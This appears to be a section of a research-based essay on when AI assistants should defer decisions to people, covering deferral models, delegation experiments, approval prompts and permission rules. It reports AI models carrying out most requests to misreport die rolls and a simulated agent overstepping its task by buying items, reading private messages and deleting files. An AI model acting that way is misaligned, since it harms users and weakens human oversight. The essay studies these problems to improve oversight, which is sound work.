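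The person who sent the agent shopping sees neither the ticked box nor the label, so she may assume that the agent just compared the products, even if the shop's preselection swayed the choice. Developers can test for this by changing which product the shop preselects. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026), a follow-up with three other models, preselects one product of each pair in half of the runs and the other product in the rest. An agent that ignored the preselection would take the preselected product half of the time on average, whatever its own preferences. The further an agent's rate is above half, the more the shop's preselection is affecting its choices.

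## When should a system ask a person to decide?

Besides having a default for when nobody answers, a system has to choose which questions to ask. If the office assistant asked about all 200 decisions, its user would have little reason to keep it. If it never asked, it would still get about four a day wrong. A simple rule is that the system should ask when the expected harm of asking is lower than the expected harm of not asking. This rule is easy to apply to an invoice but harder to apply to a lunch invitation, where nobody knows how much a mistake would matter.

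### What a question is worth

Let *p* be the chance that the system decides wrongly, *h* the chance that the person does, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the cost of interrupting her. If the system decides alone, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the average loss is *h* × *L* plus the interruption. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(*p* − *h*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that the assistant has a 400-euro invoice from a new supplier and a 20-euro order for printer paper, and that each interruption takes up 2 euros' worth of the user's time.

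| | Invoice | Printer paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant is wrong (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the user is wrong (*h*) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss from an error (*L*) | 400 euros | 20 euros |
| Expected saving from asking | 16 euros | 0.20 euros |
| Cost of interrupting (*c*) | 2 euros | 2 euros |
| Better choice | Ask | Don't ask |

The cost of interrupting varies during the day. If the user is presenting to a client, a question might cost her 20 euros, which is more than the 16 it saves. The assistant should then wait until she has finished, provided the invoice isn't due.

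High stakes alone don't justify asking the user to decide. If the user is more likely to be wrong than the assistant, asking makes the expected result worse, and a larger possible loss increases the damage.

Her error rate also depends on how the assistant asks. Someone who sees a recommendation first may simply follow it, as many people did in the experiments on automation bias. If she approves nearly everything the assistant recommends, *h* will be close to *p* and asking her will achieve very little. A designer should therefore estimate *h* from the decisions people make on the actual screen, in the time they normally have.

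### From rejecting a case to offering help

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the system should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If an error costs 400 euros and a rejection costs 2, the system should reject any case with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of error. When rejection costs less, the system makes fewer errors but leaves more cases for somebody else to handle.

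Chow's rule offers two options, to classify or to reject. A personal assistant can also do nothing, and it often lacks information about what its user wants. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, addressed this problem with LookOut, a program for Microsoft's Outlook mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

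LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a designer rates the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability that she wants an appointment is below 18 per cent, act if it is above 89 per cent, and ask in between. If she is busy and a question is worth 0.2 less whether or not she wants an appointment, the range for asking shrinks to between 36 and 67 per cent. The program would then more often act without asking, unless the designer counts an unwanted action as worse when she is busy, as Horvitz suggests.

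Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. Users took longer to be ready for calendar help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user didn't answer its question, it withdrew. When it could not identify a day and time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that is unsure can often do part of a job, such as drafting a reply without sending it.

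### Asking where the person is better

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case the system passes on, whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show that this amounts to assuming the person does equally well on every case. In their alternative, "learning to defer", the system learns both when it is likely to be wrong and when the person is.

Their example is a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide even when it is uncertain. It should also send the doctor cases about which it is fairly confident, if the doctor is even better at judging them.

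The office assistant could face the same problem. Suppose it has a 15 per cent chance of misreading an invoice in Hungarian, and its user has a 30 per cent chance. It has an 8 per cent chance of misjudging whether a note from a former client matters, and she has a 1 per cent chance. If the assistant asked her about the item it was least sure of, it would ask about the invoice, but she can help only with the note.

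Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train such a system:

1. Collect past cases with both the correct answer and the answer the person gave.
2. Add "defer" to the list of answers the model can choose.
3. Train the model to give a high probability to the correct answer and, in cases the person got right, to "defer" as well.
4. For each new case, choose whichever option has the highest probability.

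With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads the system to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Suppose that answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right and the person has a 90 per cent chance. After ideal training, the model would give the answer a probability of 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37, and "defer" 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, so it would defer. Mozannar and Sontag note that a designer can add a penalty for each question. The system then defers only if the person's advantage exceeds that penalty, as in the asking rule.

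Training the two parts together also lets a model that can't learn everything specialize in the cases that the person tends to get wrong.

In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used small photographs in ten categories and simulated an annotator from real people's labels. The annotator alone was right about 95.2 per cent of the time. The combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for a method that estimated the model's and the annotator's reliability separately. But the combined system sent 48 per cent of the images to the annotator, while the other method sent 21 per cent. That is about 23 extra images for each error it prevented. If the annotator charged 2 euros an image, this would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about 46 euros.

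A person who is less accurate than the system overall can still be worth asking. Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, but was unreliable about younger defendants. The decision-maker was less accurate than the system, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either. The system had learned to pass the decision-maker more of the cases that the decision-maker handled well.

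Combining two decision-makers can also produce new unfairness. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flagged offensive tweets. The classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets, while the simulated expert's gap was only 3 points. When a system chose between the two based on confidence, the gap rose to 44.9 points. Developers have to test the combined system because asking a fair reviewer fair questions doesn't guarantee a fair result.

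These experiments used simulated people, so they don't show how well a real reviewer would decide after a day of seeing only the cases a machine referred.

### Deferral in breast screening

Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a medical system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to defer to clinicians. On a large set of de-identified British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual double reading, in which a third reader settles disagreements, without missing a larger share of cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent.

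These figures come from past records of mammograms that clinicians had already read. The researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between the AI's reading and the clinician's. Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical.

The method also needs unusually good data. According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, it requires the AI's predictions, the clinicians' diagnoses and the true disease labels for the same images. Hospitals can collect these records because later tests often reveal who had cancer. The office assistant has no comparable record of which lunch invitations its user should have accepted.

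A newer prospective study tested a simpler division of labour. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI handled the examinations it rated as low risk, and radiologists read the rest, about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15 per cent, but the number of women called back for further tests rose by nearly as much, so the proportion of those women who had cancer stayed about the same. This is better evidence that screening can work when people see only some of the cases. However, the AI chose cases by the risk of cancer, so the study doesn't show that a system can learn where radiologists do better than it does.

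### When to check a task with many steps

When an agent carries out a long task, one wrong step can spoil the steps that follow. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole task has only a 35 per cent chance.

For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When something went wrong, they usually confirmed the error, looked through the steps from the beginning to find where it happened, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

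Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that schedules checks. They gave each step its own chance of success and assumed that an uncorrected error makes everything after it wrong. For each possible next check, the model adds up the time to confirm the result and the expected time to find an error and redo work. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

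Suppose an agent takes twelve steps of ten seconds each and makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo steps 2 to 12, which takes 110 seconds. If she also checks after step 4, it redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 30 seconds. The extra check saves 80 seconds, less the time she spends on it. If the mistake comes at step 11 instead, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the earlier check has mostly wasted her time.

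The best schedule for checks depends on the agent's reliability. In a simulated task with 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70 per cent chance of success. At 99 per cent, it placed only one check, at the end. When some steps were less reliable than others, it placed more checks around the less reliable ones. When checks took longer, it placed them further apart.

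Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people. Each person supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, once with a check only at the end and once with checks along the way. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Tasks took about 29 per cent less time when the error came early and about 2 per cent less when it came in the middle, but 4.5 per cent longer when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred to check only at the end.

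The time saving applies to tasks that go wrong. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained an error, and participants did only one extra trial without an error. If an agent makes no mistakes, intermediate checks only add time, so the benefit would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

Users spent most of the measured time waiting for the agent, with execution taking 78 per cent, confirmation 13 per cent and diagnosis 9 per cent. A user who does other work while waiting might prefer one longer check to several interruptions, even if the task takes longer to finish.

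The participants' preference is good evidence against leaving all checks to the end, but weaker evidence for the exact schedule, because nobody tried a different set of intermediate checks. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than random schedules with the best average number of checks. When a task's steps are all about equally reliable, the number of checks may matter more than their exact positions.

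### When the numbers are wrong or missing

These rules all depend on a good estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. A system's confidence is well calibrated if, among the decisions it rates as 5 per cent likely to be wrong, about 5 per cent are wrong. For the 400-euro invoice, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1.5 per cent. If the true chance is 5 per cent but the assistant estimates 1 per cent, it will pay the invoice without asking, which costs 14 euros more on average than asking would.

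Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating reliability from real use, because an agent that does well on a benchmark can still do badly in an office. The estimate could start from benchmark results and change after each success or failure. But this works only if someone notices the failures. If the assistant counts every decision without a complaint as a success, archiving the client's note will make it more confident about archiving the next one.

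The possible loss may be even harder to estimate, though an exact figure isn't always necessary. With the invoice's error rates, the assistant only has to judge whether a mistake would cost more than 50 euros. The amount on an invoice gives some idea of the loss, but an archived note gives very little, because it might be worthless or might lead to a large order. The user probably can't supply a figure for each kind of message either. Horvitz let LookOut's users either rate the outcomes or directly set the probabilities at which it would ask and act.

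Some decisions have no correct answer apart from what the user wants. In the eight-person study, an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Zhou and colleagues considered this arguably suboptimal but not objectively wrong, though their model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong. The office user's choice between a cheaper flight and a later start is similar, and the assistant can settle it only by asking her.

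A question about preferences can be worth asking even when the decision is small, because the answer may settle many later ones. If it applies to *n* similar decisions, asking pays when

*n* × (*p* − *h*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an assistant has a 25 per cent chance of choosing the wrong flight time, the user has a 5 per cent chance, and a mistake costs her the equivalent of 8 euros in inconvenience. Asking her about a single trip saves 1.60 euros on average, less than the 2 euros it costs to ask. If one answer applies to 20 trips, it saves 32 euros. The assistant should therefore ask how much she would pay for a later flight in general, and ask again if her circumstances change.

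### More questions than a person can answer

The asking rule is applied to each question separately, so it might select 40 questions on a day when the user has time for 10. The assistant could rank them by expected saving and ask the top 10, but it still needs a safe way to handle the other 30, such as waiting or choosing an option the user can reverse. Another approach, which Mozannar and Sontag call selective classification, limits how often a system may decline to decide. This protects the reviewer's time but can force the system to decide cases it should have passed to the reviewer.

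Extra questions can also make the earlier estimates wrong by hurrying the user. If hurry raises the user's error rate on the 400-euro invoice from 1 to 4.5 per cent, the expected saving falls from 16 euros to 2, which only just covers the interruption. An organisation that sends every doubtful case to the clerk with four hundred approvals may gain almost nothing from her review. People may also dislike being asked or stop reading the questions, so interruptions can have drawbacks beyond the minute each one takes.

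A person who receives a question still has to choose whether to examine it. Overman and Bayati (2025) model this situation in *The Oversight Game*. An agent chooses to act or ask, while a human chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. They prove that, under certain assumptions about both sides' incentives, any extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human. In their test with realistic tasks, a language model played the human, so the result doesn't show how people would behave.

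### Actions that cannot be undone

An error causes a smaller loss on average when the user can reverse the action. Suppose a wrong flight would cost her 300 euros, and asking her first would reduce the chance of error by two percentage points. If the ticket is non-refundable, asking saves an average of 6 euros, which is more than the 2 euros it costs. If cancellation is free and she has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the mistake in time, the average loss from an error falls to 30 euros, and asking saves only 60 cents, which is less than it costs.

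But irreversibility is also a separate reason to ask, because the estimates in the calculation may be wrong. If the assistant is worse at booking refundable flights than its developer thought, the user can cancel a few and the developer can correct the estimate. If the developer has overestimated how well it judges which files to delete, nobody may notice until the user has lost something she needed. Asking also lets her wait for more information, such as the supplier's message about a delivery charge, before she commits.

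A designer can reasonably require a system to ask a person before taking a large, irreversible action, even when the expected saving alone would not justify asking. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest research on checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy.

An assistant that asked before every irreversible action would ask too many questions. It can't take back an email once someone has read it, for example, but most emails don't matter enough to justify a question. Designers can make some actions reversible by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes or moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. This reduces the possible loss without interrupting anyone, but only if the user notices the mistake in time. The assistant should still wait for the user's answer before making a large payment to an unfamiliar account.

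## How do people respond when a system offers to decide or to let them decide?

An assistant that waits for its user's answer before making a large payment still has to word the question. The cost rule for asking determines when it should interrupt her, but her response also depends on how the message divides the decision between them. Three messages sound similar but require her to do different things.

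| Message | What she has to do | What her silence means |
|---|---|---|
| "I can decide this for you" | Say who should decide | Nobody has decided, and the decision is still hers |
| "You should decide this" | Make the decision | Nobody has decided, and the system needs a rule for the deadline |
| "I have decided; tell me if you object" | Notice the message, judge the decision and speak up if it is wrong | The decision stands |

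When an assistant asks "Shall I choose, or would you like to?", the user can answer in a second without looking at the options, so she may let the assistant choose without knowing what it will choose. If it says "You should decide this", she has more work to do, and she can't do it well unless the assistant also passes on what it has found out. If it says "I have decided", she can only veto the decision, and if she is in a meeting until the deadline and doesn't read the message, the decision goes ahead as if she had consented.

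A product can also mix up these messages. For example, an assistant might write "I can book this for you," which sounds like an offer the user has to accept, and then book after ten minutes without an answer.

### Knowing what you know

When a system offers to decide, the person has to judge whether she or the system would do better. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested how well people make that judgment and how well an AI system judges when to hand a decision to a person.

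In an earlier working paper, Fügener and colleagues describe the main experiment. They asked 449 people to sort 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels each time, and paid them five cents for each correct answer. Some people worked alone. Others could press a button to delegate a photograph to an image-recognition system, and they knew how accurate it was. In a third arrangement, the system passed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below people's average accuracy.

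| Who did the work | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who had the button did not do significantly better than people who worked alone, and they did worse than the AI alone. But when the AI delegated, the result came close to the 89.9 per cent that a perfect division of the work would have achieved. Of 146 pairings of the AI with a person, only three did worse than the AI alone.

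A simple rule for delegating is to do the task yourself if you are sure of the answer and hand it over if you are not. This requires an accurate sense of what you know, which psychologists call metaknowledge. People delegated more often as difficulty rose among easier photographs, but their choices were unrelated to difficulty among photographs that fewer than 70 per cent of people could label.

A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether participants simply needed better instructions. Explaining the rule raised the share of photographs they delegated from 13 to 34 per cent, so they were willing to use the AI, but their accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Enforcing the rule, by delegating automatically whenever people said they were less than certain, raised their accuracy to 77.5 per cent, about the same as the AI alone. In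 a later experiment, showing people the correct answer after each photograph had no detectable effect on how much they delegated or how well they did.

People could judge their own accuracy somewhat. When they kept a photograph instead of delegating it and felt certain, they were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when they felt least certain. But their certainty was unreliable on the hard photographs, where a good decision about delegating would have helped most.

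The AI's advantage may not carry over to every system either. Its confidence scores were unusually informative, since they implied that it would get 77 in 100 answers right on average, and it did. The researchers also calculated the 87 per cent afterwards from people who had labelled all the photographs, so nobody in that group thought a machine had passed them the hard ones.

The experiment gives the office assistant a reason not to ask its user who would be better at reading a Hungarian invoice, since she may not know. It is less relevant to asking whether she would rather sleep until seven or save 30 euros, because she is the authority on that. A deferral offer therefore makes more sense for a question about her preferences than for one about her ability.

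### Handing over a choice one might regret

People also delegate for reasons unrelated to who would choose better. Steffel and Williams (2017), in *Delegating Decisions*, report eight experiments in which people could choose for themselves or let someone else choose. In one, 366 students were to receive a free pair of earphones. When the choice was between silver earbuds and black headphones, 11 per cent asked the experimenter to pick, compared with 28 per cent when it was between silver and grey earbuds.

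One explanation is that people delegate when a choice isn't worth the effort. In another experiment, people imagined choosing a new doctor, with their current doctor offering to choose for them. Making the choice harder raised delegation from 29 to 44 per cent, but whether they could switch doctors freely or were bound for a year made no detectable difference. People also delegated to helpers who weren't experts. When a friend who had seen neither of two films offered to pick one, 54 per cent of people accepted if they liked the films about equally, compared with 30 per cent if they clearly preferred one.

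Steffel and Williams argue that people want to avoid the regret of having made a bad choice themselves. People who imagined disliking an ice cream felt less responsible if the server had picked it (4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7) than if they had picked it themselves (5.9). In a statistical analysis, expected regret also helped explain why harder choices led to more delegation, while expected disappointment did so only through regret. This statistical evidence is weaker because the researchers measured these feelings rather than changing them.

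In a separate set of experiments published in 2016, Steffel, Williams and a colleague found that people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice if they were making it for someone else, according to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016) reports that people were less willing to delegate if they would still be officially responsible.

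All these people delegated to other people. An AI assistant can't be embarrassed or lose its job, so delegating to one may relieve people of less blame, though "the system chose it" could still be a convenient excuse in an office. If so, a manager may accept the assistant's offer to rank candidates for redundancy because the choice is unpleasant. Managers would then tend to hand over the decisions that most need a responsible person.

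Describing a choice in jargon can also make people more likely to hand it over. Steffel and Williams described the same treatments for a neck injury to 296 students, in either plain language or medical jargon. Of the students given plain language, 20 per cent asked the doctor to decide, compared with 38 per cent of those given jargon. The gap remained among students who remembered all the details correctly. If an assistant describes a hotel booking by its rate code and cancellation class, a person may therefore answer "you choose" even though they would have had a clear preference if told the price and how far they would have to walk.

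### Letting the machine do the cheating

A vague instruction can spare a person from saying something she would rather not say. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting a higher number. Some reported their own rolls and others had a machine report for them. The machine's instructions took one of three forms:

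- a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2";
- a choice among sets of example reports for the machine to learn from;
- a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who instructed a machine with rules, 50 per cent with examples and 15 per cent with the dial. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved in much the same way. The researchers had to define honesty differently for each form of instruction, but the main findings held when they compared the reported numbers instead. Unlike writing a rule, turning a dial toward profit lets someone get the machine to lie without telling it to.

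When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask for significantly more cheating from an AI model than from a human agent. Three of the four AI models carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating and the fourth carried out 79 per cent, though all four models are now old. Human agents often refused, even though they earned more by complying. Adding a direct prohibition on misreporting die rolls to the user's instructions reduced the cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did.

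Köbis and colleagues compared ways of giving instructions, not ways of making offers, but their result suggests how an offer might go wrong. Asking "Shall I get you as much back on expenses as I can?" works rather like the dial, whereas asking "Was Tuesday's dinner for 84 euros with a client?" makes the user give a true or false answer. If the assistant has to ask about something the user could be tempted to misstate, it should ask about the specific fact.

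### What to show when the system is unsure

When a system hands a case to a person, it can show that it was unsure, give its best guess, do both or do neither. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared all four options, using an AI that looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. By passing on only the doubtful 1 per cent or so, the AI could cut the monthly load for human reviewers from about 109,000 images to 1,000.

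The researchers showed each of 198 people 80 of these doubtful images and varied the message above the image. They picked the images so that the AI was right about half of them.

| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The two figures for a visible guess are calculated from Bondi and colleagues' averages. People did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its guess. The notice may have led them to expect a hard image and concentrate, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

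Without the notice, seeing the AI's guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the AI had got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had got wrong. The gain was smaller than the loss because people tended to agree with the AI where it was right even without seeing its guess.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when a system should show its guess. If *r* is the share of referred cases in which the guess is right, showing it changes accuracy by

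5.1 × *r* − 8.7 × (1 − *r*)

points. The result is positive only if *r* is above about 63 per cent. Over all the images it deferred, the AI was right about 58 per cent of the time, so showing its guess would still have done slight harm. A system that defers only when it is close to guessing should probably keep the guess to itself, at least until the person has answered.

Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern will hold for other data, other uses or people with more expertise. The notice helped both specialists who took the test, but the details differed. It is safer to conclude only that people's accuracy depends on the message. That weakens any forecast that assumes people judge a case the same way whoever sends it, including Fügener and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent.

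### A small adjustment

Another kind of message presents a decision and lets the person change it a little. Its appeal comes partly from what Fügener and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that, after seeing mistakes, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only small changes. The size of the permitted change made little difference to people's preference.

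People seem to want some say in the decision, but not necessarily much. Giving them a small say can still lead to better decisions. If the algorithm is more accurate than the person, letting her adjust its forecast only slightly gets her to use it and stops her from spoiling the forecast.

Letting users adjust a system's decision gives them real control only if the permitted adjustment is large enough to correct the system's errors. Suppose an automated office assistant proposes the 6.40 flight and lets its user move the departure by up to half an hour. She may feel that she has influenced the decision, but if she needs the nine o'clock flight, she can't choose it. A three-hour limit would let her correct the mistake. A designer can check this by taking past decisions that users later regretted and counting how many the permitted adjustment would have fixed. If it would have fixed almost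 none, the option to adjust makes people more comfortable with the system without letting them correct it.

### What developers tell their assistants

Two developers have published general instructions that bear on when their models should ask the user questions. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". OpenAI also treats controlling side effects as a way to limit the harm from mistakes. When instructions are incomplete, it expects an agent to fill in the details itself but to be careful about what it changes in the real world.

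*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in an earlier version of the spec. The first half is easy to overlook, but an assistant following it would have told the office user that it had put price before sleep.

Anthropic published its new constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It relies mainly on broad principles and the model's judgment. The Decoder quotes an instruction to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The passage is about giving people frank information, so applying it to deferral takes some interpretation. It could support letting a user choose her own flight, since she can decide what is good for her, or choosing for her, since she may have decided that she doesn't want to be asked about flights.

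An instruction to ask people questions "as appropriate" is hard to test, because an auditor can't search a log for questions the system should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, and keeps such rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. The same reasoning favours a fixed rule for a few consequential actions in an office, such as always confirming a first payment to a new account. An auditor can search the log for payments that broke this rule.

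Agents don't always ask when a request is ambiguous. The web agent that guessed where the aquarium visitors lived could have found out with one short question. This one example doesn't show how often agents guess without asking.

Counting a system's questions doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. Anthropic has data on how often its coding agent Claude Code pauses for clarification, but a high count could come from good judgment or from needless caution. A fair test needs both ambiguous and clear requests. Suppose that 20 of the office assistant's 200 daily decisions are truly ambiguous. An assistant that asks about all 200 catches all 20, as does one that asks about only those 20. They differ only on the 180 clear cases, where the first assistant's needless questions would make it too tedious to use.

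### "I wanted it done, not discussed"

A user who hands over a task may reasonably object that being asked who should decide leaves her with part of the work. If the office assistant asked "Shall I choose, or would you like to?" about all 200 decisions, and each reply took 20 seconds, she would spend over an hour a day just saying who should decide. She would still have to make the decisions she kept for herself.

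The objection is less convincing when she has a preference that the assistant has no information about. Even with the nearly identical earbuds, 72 per cent of the students chose for themselves when they could have let the experimenter choose. The students had not handed over the task beforehand, so they may have been keener to choose than someone who had. But most people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment still preferred to check a task along the way after handing it over. Someone who delegates the planning of a trip may not mean to delegate every choice involved.

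Much of the burden comes from the form of the question. Suppose the assistant writes:

> Your usual hotel in Lyon is full. Shall I choose another one, or would you like to?

The user can't answer sensibly without knowing what the alternatives are. If she says "you choose", the assistant has permission but still doesn't know what she wants. If she says "I will", she has to start a search that it has probably already done. And if she says nothing, neither of them knows who is supposed to find her a bed. A better message would be:

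> Your usual hotel in Lyon is full. Two others have rooms. One is a 5-minute walk from your meeting and costs 175 euros, and the other is 25 minutes away by tram and costs 120 euros. Which do you prefer? If you haven't answered by 18.00, I will reserve the nearer one, which you can cancel for free until noon tomorrow. Should I make the same trade-off on later trips?

This question takes longer to read, but she can answer it in two words, and her answer may spare her from being asked again next month. She knows what she wants, so she can answer without judging who is better at choosing hotels, which she may not know. She also learns, while she can still act, how her silence will be interpreted.

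The sentence about 18.00 reveals which hotel the assistant would pick and may sway her toward it. The assistant could leave that sentence out and wait, but both hotels might fill up. With free cancellation, naming the fallback seems better. If the room were non-refundable, the assistant should hold off booking and ask her again before the rooms run out.

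## Do approval prompts keep people in control?

The hotel question lets the user choose between two options. An approval prompt leaves her less to decide, because the agent has already picked an action and needs only her permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15.

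In principle, a prompt before every action lets the user veto anything the agent does, but she has less control if she reads later prompts less carefully than the first. This decline in attention as prompts are repeated is called approval fatigue. It can set in quickly because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a single request to reorganise part of a program can trigger dozens of prompts.

### Warnings before AI agents

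Security researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. Felt and colleagues (2012) studied the screens that listed an Android app's permissions before installation, and Akhawe and Felt (2013) ran a large field study of browser security warnings. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), few people paid attention to the permission screens or understood them, and the effect of a warning depended strongly on its design.

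Hospitals had similar trouble with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. Doctors override most of these alerts, often for good reason, such as when a patient has taken the two drugs together for years. But a doctor who has dismissed many irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93 per cent of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, but uses it to argue that manual approval offers less protection than it seems to.

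A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because most of a good agent's requests deserve approval. If the office assistant asked about all 200 of its daily decisions, a user who refused exactly the four bad ones would approve 98 per cent.

The same approval rate can also come from very different behaviour. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 prompts, 50 of which they should refuse, and both approve 930, or 93 per cent. The careful developer refuses all 50 bad requests and 20 harmless ones. The careless developer refuses 70 at random without reading them, which stops 3.5 bad requests on average.

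To interpret the rate, we would need to know how many requests people should have refused. Experiments can provide this because the researchers decide in advance which requests are bad.

### Rules written in advance

Letting people write rules before the agent starts can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent that tried to take 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. The assigned tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

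Some people approved or refused every action. For others, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the person the remaining ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never". Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

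| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who used their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than people with model review, but that difference was not reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

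The rules offered little protection because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. People then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them.

Choosing "ask" was understandable, since people didn't know what the assistant would try to do. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked purchases they needed. But every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked nothing they needed, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". Many also changed their minds. In 56 cases, people saw a prompt for an overreaching action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

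It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved more at the prompts. This is partly because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, which left the more willing people to answer them. But that can't explain why the whole group blocked less overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this. People reported high control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

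Model review also had discouraging results. The model picked out every case of overreach and removed most of the routine prompts, but people still approved nearly half of those cases and did no better than people who saw all 18 actions.

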